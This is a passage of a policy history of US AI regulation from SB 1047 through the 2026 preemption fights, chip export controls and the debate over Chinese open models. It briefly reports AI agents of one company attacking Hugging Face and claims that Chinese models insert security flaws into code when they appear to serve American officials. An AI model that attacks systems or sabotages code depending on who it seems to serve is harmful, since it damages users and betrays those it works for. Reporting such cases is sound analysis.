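No single organisation ran the opposition. CalChamber led the trade associations. By early April it was writing to legislators and arguing that the bill would stop Californian companies from building AI to defend against dangerous models made elsewhere (CalChamber, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator mobilised startups, while Chamber of Progress and R Street collected signatures from other organisations. The open letter names no organiser, but its first three signers are the Berkeley computer scientists Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia.

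These efforts overlapped. R Street published its own letter and signed the one from Chamber of Progress. The open letter's signers included Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, Chris Lengerich of Context Fund and the head of the Digital First Project, which had signed R Street's letter. Some of the messages on the open letter share sentences. Gonzalez and Arun Rao, who taught at UCLA, both wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", and described such models in nearly identical words as essential to AI research and safety. An AI founder began a sentence the same way. They may have copied one another or started from the same draft.

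The opponents coordinated, but only loosely, and they wanted different things. R Street asked Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The open letter said its signers favoured evidence-based regulation, although one of them asked for less regulation of any kind in California. Zachary Kallenborn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that the risks of AI were "worth worry" and needed better study first.

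A year later, Wiener's lighter bill, SB 53, met a much smaller opposition. Anthropic supported it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named two outright opponents, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had all opposed SB 1047 outright, but their position on SB 53 was to oppose it unless legislators amended it.

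## China hawks: against rules at home, divided over chips (2025 and 2026)

Ion Stoica and Marc Andreessen had warned about Chinese competition, but the issue was a minor theme in the fight over SB 1047. Under President Trump, competition with China became a leading federal argument against safety rules. Many China hawks, who judge AI policy first by its effect on that competition, accepted the argument. But they disagreed about whether American companies should sell China the chips it needs to compete.

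### DeepSeek, Paris and the race argument

According to the race argument, rules slow American AI companies while Chinese companies keep going, so China takes the lead in a technology that decides economic and military power. Its most persistent advocate was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI and cryptocurrency.

The China hawks' argument gained force in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Sacks thought R1 was comparable to a model OpenAI had released about four months earlier, and put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. American stocks lost more than $1 trillion. DeepSeek said it had trained the model for under $6 million, although Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, notes that this figure excludes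 the cost of earlier research.

Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same" (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). R1 was weak evidence for this. It showed that a Chinese company could cheaply get close to the best American models, but not that Biden's order had delayed any American model.

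In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. In the passages that From the New World reprinted, his argument is closer to the investors' argument about "little tech" than to the argument about a race with China. The newsletter's writer brought in China, claiming that British and European influence on American policy had hurt the American AI industry and helped China. After the speech, investors who disliked regulation and hawks who feared China could both cite the administration's stated policy.

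Sacks repeated the argument as the proposals changed, applying it to state AI laws in January 2026. In June he said that an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make the US lose the race to China. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that he put the US lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts".

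In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reads this as an answer to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. But Congress had not enacted that proposal, so no federal approval law had slowed the companies Moonshot was catching up with.

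### Testing the argument

The argument holds only if the rules would noticeably slow American companies, China would not slow down, and America's lead matters more than the risks the rules are meant to reduce.

Publishing a safety plan barely delays a large laboratory, but waiting for approval delays it more. Under the Trump administration's voluntary framework, companies give officials access to frontier models 30 days before release, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*. If Congress made that wait compulsory, American companies would release their models a month later, which would cut a six-month lead to five months. The loss would not grow with each new model, because a laboratory can train the next one while it waits.

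A rule that slowed research itself would be more serious. If it cut the pace of American progress by a tenth while China kept its pace, the United States would lose 1.2 months a year, and a six-month lead would be gone in five years. The race argument is therefore much stronger against limits on training than against a disclosure law like SB 53.

Sacks thought it obvious that China would not restrict its own companies. Meyer replied that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Those rules may do little to slow China's best laboratories, which would be unlikely to stop just because American ones did. But China's pace also depends on American technology. DeepSeek admitted that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that the White House says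 Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American models. If Chinese companies learn that much from American models, delaying an American release would delay them too.

The premise that the lead matters more than the risk is the hardest to test. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a lead in AI compounds because AI helps improve AI. "The further you get ahead, the further you get ahead," he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). If he is right, even a small loss of ground now could become a large one later. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the same process, AI helping to build its successors, as a reason to slow down.

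A lead also doesn't protect a country from its own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the leading companies, and Sacks himself described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". Some safety rules would protect the lead. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to guard their models against theft.

By Sacks's own estimates, America's lead over China grew between January 2025 and June 2026. These estimates are rough guesses, and American companies faced few binding rules in that period, so the estimates don't show that rules are harmless. But they fit poorly with a warning that America was falling behind. After K3 came out, McGuire estimated that China was six to eight months behind.

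McGuire makes a more careful version of the argument. He wants domestic and international safety rules soon, and doesn't think the country should wait for a large cyberattack first. But he believes that as long as China is close behind, strict American rules will be very hard to pass and perhaps unwise, and Chinese companies will cut corners on safety because they think they can catch up. He would therefore deny China American computing power and use the longer lead to regulate. He doesn't say how long a lead would be enough, though, so a legislator could accept his whole plan and still put off the rules indefinitely.

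### Two ways to win the race

Sacks and McGuire both want America to stay ahead, but they disagree about Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use.

| | Sell American technology widely | Deny China advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leading holders | Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang | Mast, Representative John Moolenaar, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, McGuire |
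| How America stays ahead | Other countries, including China, depend on its products | China lacks the computing power to catch up |
| Federal control over chips | Licences that the administration can grant | Bans, review by Congress, tracking of chips |
| Rules for American models | Sacks opposes mandatory approval | No common position |

The last row matters because a hawk on chips may not oppose safety rules. Fox News reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting off American cooperation with China on AI after DeepSeek's release. He later joined Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

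Supporters of chip sales argue that exports keep China dependent on American technology, while strict limits help Chinese suppliers. In Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, Sacks blamed Biden's controls for the progress of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Supporters of controls answer that computing power is what China lacks most. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer in early 2025 that the controls had cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, but that the gap would widen as American companies installed newer chips.

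Sacks's two positions are hard to reconcile. If a delay of even a month matters, selling computing power to China should worry him at least as much as a safety test does. He can reply that China would otherwise buy from Huawei, but that argument holds only if American chips replace Chinese ones, and a country short of computing power would probably use both.

The administration was divided too. The writer Leighton Woodhouse, a harsh critic of Trump's technology policy, lists Sacks and Lutnick as supporters of chip sales to China. He lists Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as opponents. He also observes that AI laboratories don't share Nvidia's interest in these sales, because Chinese models built on Nvidia's chips compete with theirs. A laboratory may support chip controls because it fears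 China, fears AI or wants less competition.

### The H20, the H200 and the GAIN AI Act

In April 2025 the administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export limits. In July it reversed course. In August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, and he later put a 25% fee on a stronger chip, the H200, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The fees raised money for the Treasury but did not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military.

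Banks, a Republican, and Warren, a Democrat, tried a different approach with the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the final version. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure.

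Startups that train models might have gained from priority access to chips. Eastland names Nvidia and the White House as opponents of the measure, but no investment firm on either side. The investment firms that defended "little tech" apparently didn't see this as a reason to oppose Nvidia, the main supplier of chips.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. That month Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licences for powerful chips going to China and other rivals, and let Congress block a licence, much as it reviews large arms sales.

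### Hawks and safety advocates on the same side

Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. By then the bill also included a two-year ban on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

In its *Action Alert* (2026), the hawkish foreign-policy group FDD Action had urged members to support the bill. So had Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safety rules. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Republicans a fact sheet saying that China had admitted it couldn't beat America without better chips, and that the bill would speed up exports to allies. These points about winning the race were sensible ones to make to Republicans, but they also support the premise that Sacks uses against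 safety rules, that the race comes first.

Sacks opposed the bill, and Laura Loomer, an activist and Trump ally, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". Both objected to limiting the president's authority. Mast said Loomer was repeating Nvidia's lobbying points. Two other Republicans alleged that people were being paid to attack the bill online, though reports of the meeting include no proof. Representative Darrell Issa, who voted present, objected that "Congress is not a good regulator", an argument familiar to free-market groups.

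A large majority of the committee supported the bill, but members disagreed about the H200 sales to China that Trump had already approved. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee rejected, along party lines, an amendment declaring that these sales endanger national security. Republicans supported limits on future sales but would not condemn these. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, voted for the bill even though he wanted it to ban H200 sales outright.

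### The affair and the defense bill

The bill was still awaiting a full House vote when the *New York Times* reported, on 29 October 2026, on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping restricted Nvidia chips reach China, and American intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed it to. He told House members he hadn't believed she was an intelligence asset. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast accused him of "willful blindness".

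The allegations about Megaspeed concerned smuggling, so the affair strengthened the case for tracking chips, but it was much weaker evidence about whether legal sales helped China. Licensing records that Mast released on 19 November were better evidence on that. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

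Both House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt made the conservative case for leaving them out in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), arguing that they would harm the American chip industry. On 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to his committee, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include three measures:

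- **AI Overwatch Act:** blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- **Chip Security Act:** tells the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or monitoring advanced chips sent abroad.
- **Match Act:** restricts sales to China of the machines that make chips.

Congress still had to pass the defense bill, and the chip ban was narrower than the uproar suggested, because Trump already opposed selling Blackwells to China. The ban would prevent him from changing his mind about them, but the H200 is a generation older. An industry group that included Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia made a concession and said it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software.

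None of the three measures would require an American developer to test a model or publish a safety plan. Safety advocates who wanted to slow China had powerful allies for that purpose, but the coalition had not agreed to impose any duty on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What to do about Chinese open models

Another quarrel began in July 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. American companies could build on a Chinese model that was nearly as good as its American rivals and cost less. The administration considered a ban.

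Open-model advocates concluded that America should release more models of its own. The July letter that Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz signed presented open weights as a way to keep American technology ahead. It eventually had 235 signers, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Nearly 200 startups also told the administration that they relied on Chinese open models because they couldn't afford the best American ones. Sacks took their side and accused closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

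These advocates have a good point about the rest of the world. Lawfare describes officials in Malaysia who see Chinese open models as "something you can control". A ban in the United States would not change these officials' minds, but a cheap American alternative might.

The hawks worry about American open-weight releases because of distillation. If Chinese companies can already use it to copy part of a closed model's abilities, publishing the weights of an equally good model would make that copying unnecessary. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz replied, "What a stupid thing to say". Both men had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

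McGuire would ban Chinese models and leave American open models alone. His ban would stop American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies, stop cloud providers from hosting the models, and forbid anyone to run them on American chips. Individuals who downloaded one would not go to jail. He says there is evidence that Chinese models are more likely to put security flaws into code when they appear to be working for American officials, and that nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights. The same limit applies to inspecting American models, but their developers are subject to American courts.

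Such a ban would reduce the risk of sabotage more than the risk of misuse, since a criminal could still download K3. So safety advocates had reason to prefer testing what a model can do. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every model, American or Chinese, for dangers including cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the result. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he warned that stronger models could give China a lasting military advantage, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K3 as U.S.-China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026).

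The hawks had not obtained a ban on K3, and CEPA judged that opponents of a ban seemed to be winning. Lutnick was reportedly looking for ways to encourage American laboratories to publish more open models. The administration's 30-day framework covered only closed models, so safety advocates had no test for open ones, which cannot be recalled once released.

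## The fight over overriding state AI laws (May 2025 to December 2026)

While Congress argued about which chips China could buy, technology companies were asking it for a national law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Opponents of safety rules had mostly tried to defeat bills one at a time in 2023 and 2024, but by the summer of 2025 many wanted to stop them all at once.

They had a practical reason, which was the number of state bills they had to fight. The law firm Goodwin (2025) put the number of AI bills then moving through state legislatures at more than 1,000. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, later counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that sells the same product everywhere has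 to win nearly all of the fights that affect it. If 20 bills would seriously hurt a company, and its lobbyists have an independent 90% chance of defeating each one, the chance of defeating all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In Connecticut in 2026, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in committee and asked the governor to veto it, and failed both times.

Preemption would have settled these fights all at once, but the industry's allies would have had to give up much more to support it. A group that had opposed SB 1047 lost nothing it valued when Newsom vetoed that bill. Supporting a ban on state AI laws would also mean giving up laws on children's chatbots, deepfakes, scams and the imitation of singers' voices. The industry also had to keep its allies behind its own proposed text, while everyone who liked any existing state law could unite against it.

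### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's tax and spending bill. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* describes the moratorium as exempting laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as general privacy laws. On that reading, states could have kept their ordinary consumer laws but not most rules written for AI.

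Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. His committee made the ban a condition of federal funding, so states had to agree not to regulate AI if they wanted a share of certain broadband funds. The committee's first version put $500 million at stake, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The condition probably helped the measure fit into a budget bill, but it created new opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators disliked the threat to popular internet grants as well as to their states' AI laws.

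The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a much more varied group of opponents.

| Position | Who | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
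| For | Cruz, White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Microsoft, Meta | Differing state laws slow American companies and help China |
| Against | Most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | States have a right to regulate AI |
| Against | State attorneys general from both parties | States can act fastest when consumers get hurt |
| Against | Bereaved parents, Common Sense Media | Children need protection from chatbots |
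| Against | Senator Marsha Blackburn and other conservative critics of Big Tech | Congress has protected neither children nor artists |
| Against | EPIC, Consumer Federation of America | States are the ones protecting consumers |
| Against | AI safety advocates | The industry wants to avoid accountability |

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the companies' case to Cruz, saying he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued a chatbot company, saying that its product pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Altman and Garcia were talking about different laws. Rules about how chatbots speak to children have little to do with safety plans for frontier models, but the moratorium covered both.

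The ethics researchers don't appear in Brown and O'Brien's account, although they had a lot to lose from the moratorium. It would have blocked AB 2013, which gave them some of the training-data disclosure they had asked for, and SB 53, which legislators were still debating.

### How a compromise became a 99 to 1 defeat

On the last weekend of June, Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. He offered to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. But critics noticed that states still could not have enforced AI rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law that makes chatbots safer for children is bound to burden them, so companies could have asked a court to decide whether the burden was too heavy.

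Blackburn accepted the deal but abandoned it within a day. She told MeriTalk that the provision could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On Monday night she joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) names Republican Susan Collins as a third sponsor. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it. The one dissenter, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed Trump's whole budget bill.

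The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Once Blackburn abandoned the deal, senators who had been willing to vote for it had little reason to go on record for a measure that was going to fail. Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle. She said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed national ones on children's online safety and privacy. Later drafts tried to meet her objection that the moratorium took away state laws without replacing them.

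### Conservative populists and the technology industry

Republicans had complained for years that technology companies hosted child abuse material and suppressed conservative speech. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, describes how both sides tried to move past these complaints when Trump returned to office. Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance between technology and the family, arguing that technology could make it easier to work from home and lower the cost of education. Ehrett thinks the alliance had collapsed a year later because social conservatives and technologists have incompatible ideas of what a human being is, and AI made that impossible to ignore.

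This may be true of the thinkers on each side, but the moratorium fight can be explained without it. Sanders and Blackburn talked about children, musicians and the powers of the states. Public opinion also gave Republican politicians a reason to distrust the industry. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from that year in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

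These conservatives opposed the technology industry but did not necessarily want safety tests for frontier models. They still greatly helped safety advocates, because Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and a moratorium would have made that law costly or pointless.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, uses this division to explain why Sacks attacked effective altruists and safety advocates so often, even though populists were far more hostile to technology. No Republican senator is an effective altruist, so Sacks could make these attacks without losing support in his party. If he had dismissed worries about jobs and children's mental health the same way, powerful Republicans would have turned against him. Leicht also suspects that the "tech right", Trump's supporters in the technology industry, gave up on the moratorium early, once it became a prominent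 issue they were likely to lose. Bloomberg Government reports that Sacks and his allies supported the measure, but they could have done so and still decided it wasn't worth a fight with Republican governors.

### Who changed sides, and who split

Newsom is the clearest case of someone who blocked a safety bill and later opposed the industry. Cruz named him among those who "hated the moratorium". Newsom's position was consistent, because he had objected to SB 1047's design, not to state AI laws in general.

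Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, proposed a deal combining federal preemption with rules on frontier safety, and Leicht endorsed it. Someone with Ball's views could reasonably accept a federal safety rule in exchange for avoiding many state ones. Leicht gave the industry's supporters another reason to accept the deal. He thought that by fighting safety advocates they wasted money and attention they would need against the populists, whose voters mattered more to the party.

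Other opponents of SB 1047 now had to decide which of their objections mattered most, because those objections supported different positions on preemption. EFF, for example, had argued that speculative catastrophes drew attention from present harms. That argument was a good reason to defend state laws on hiring software and deepfakes, but opponents who had mainly disliked vague duties on developers might have welcomed preemption.

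The free-market groups mostly chose the second option. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, reported with some regret that nearly 100 state AI laws would stay in force and nearly 1,000 bills were pending. In May 2026, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom added that preemption would get harder the longer Congress waited, as states kept passing different laws.

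EPIC took the opposite side and kept that position through every later proposal. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) likewise described the states as the only governments seriously trying to protect consumers and workers. Free-market and civil-liberties groups had both warned about officials having too much power over AI, and they could work together while the question was whether to give officials more. They split when the industry asked Congress to take away powers that states already had. The free-market groups thought 50 legislatures were obstructing a single national market, while EPIC expected that nobody would act if the states couldn't.

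### The order of December 2025

House Republicans tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new preemption language that they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. This time Trump openly asked Congress to act, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced a letter from 36 state attorneys general opposing the plan. Most of their examples were unrelated to frontier safety. The letter mentioned scams, chatbots that encourage delusions, and AI tools that behave inappropriately with children, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*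 (2025).

Congress passed no moratorium, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's populist supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

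EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, answered that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right about the formal power, but the administration could pressure a state without it, as it did in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and that Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because businesses had already been pushing back against the law. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state law either.

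In Utah the administration intervened against a fellow Republican. State Representative Doug Fiefia, who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286, a frontier-safety bill with the same compute threshold as California's. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and those with popular chatbots to have a child-protection plan as well. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won the primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result suggests that defying the White House on AI did him little harm with Republican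 voters, though many other things affect a primary.

### The case for one national standard

The argument for a national standard is strongest where a law governs how developers build a model, because a laboratory trains one model for the whole country and can't easily train it differently for each state. Differences between state laws on employers' use of AI are manageable, since employers in Illinois and Ohio already follow different labour laws.

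Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, also pointed to laws that are hard to obey together, such as some online-safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too hard.

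His age-verification example is a real conflict, but many differences between state laws are milder. A developer that must report incidents within 15 days in one state and three days in another can report every incident within three days. Frontier-safety laws in particular had begun to look alike. New York's governor had proposed adopting SB 53's language, and Fiefia's bill used California's threshold.

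In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Only about $39 billion of this would be savings in the ordinary sense. The other $561 billion would be extra tax revenue, because he assumed that companies would adopt AI faster without state laws and so become more productive.

If the government collects about 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in additional output over the decade. That is roughly 1% of what the American economy is likely to produce in that time, which isn't absurd but is a lot to attribute to state AI laws. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumed, the extra revenue would fall to about $280 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent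 estimate. Because the figure estimates federal savings, it doesn't subtract the harm that state laws prevent. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what the country would gain by overriding SB 53, which applies to a handful of companies.

Butler accepted that a national law could bring consistency. He wanted Congress to match the strongest protections in any state and let courts resolve direct conflicts as usual. If Congress did this well, states would have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get most of the uniformity they asked for. But they would also be held to the strictest rules in the country, which they presumably did not want.

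Fiefia conceded more, because he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That would eventually leave much of what his own bill covered to the federal government. But he argued that states had acted because Congress had done nothing, and he didn't want to give up state rules in exchange for a promise. In June 2026 he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter warning that companies would use even a temporary preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

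### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

The proposals of 2026 were narrower than the moratorium. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update reports that it would bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when others use their models unlawfully, but would let states enforce general child-protection laws. The exception for child-protection laws met part of the populists' objection, but the framework conceded nothing on frontier safety. EPIC called it "light on protection" the day it appeared.

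In June Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and admit independent auditors every six months. These duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

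Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, although it threatened developers with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Safety groups attacked the preemption, even though the draft included audits they might have been expected to like. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also objected. The draft would also have set back the ethics researchers' old demands by overriding AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarks.

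The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the draft as a single standard that state attorneys general could enforce alongside the federal government. The office compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act. The comparison fits enforcement, but it fits preemption less well because that law generally lets states set stricter limits on pollution from factories and power plants.

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the safety part of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas, all concerned with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names three existing laws as the clause's targets: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and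 an Illinois law.

| State law | House moratorium (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans for frontier models (SB 53) | Blocked for ten years | Overridden for three years | Overridden |
| Summaries of training data (AB 2013) | Blocked for ten years | Overridden for three years | Probably survives |
| Duties on employers who use hiring software | Blocked for ten years | Survive | Survive |
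| Rules on chatbots used by children | Blocked for ten years | Survive if they govern use | Survive |

By July, the groups that cared about children, consumers or workers had much less to fear, and the dispute had narrowed to the laws that safety advocates had fought for. *ICYMI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, reports that Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, now backed the bill because the new clause resolved its main objection.

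Safety groups disagreed over whether the bill offered enough in exchange for giving up state laws. It offered more than any state had, including a federal power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, called it "a step in the right direction". AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, called it the strongest federal proposal so far but didn't want state laws to lapse before their replacements were ready. That was a sensible worry, since the bill gave officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

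Some support came from the market-friendly right. *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praising the bill for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. CCIA was not among the nine organisations whose praise the office collected, possibly only because it was still weighing the terms.

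### The November plan for a federal floor

Crowell & Moring noted that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, but it had not reached the House floor. After Democrats won both chambers, Trahan had less need for Republican votes in the coming Congress. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, so SB 53 would stand wherever it was stricter. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not signed on.

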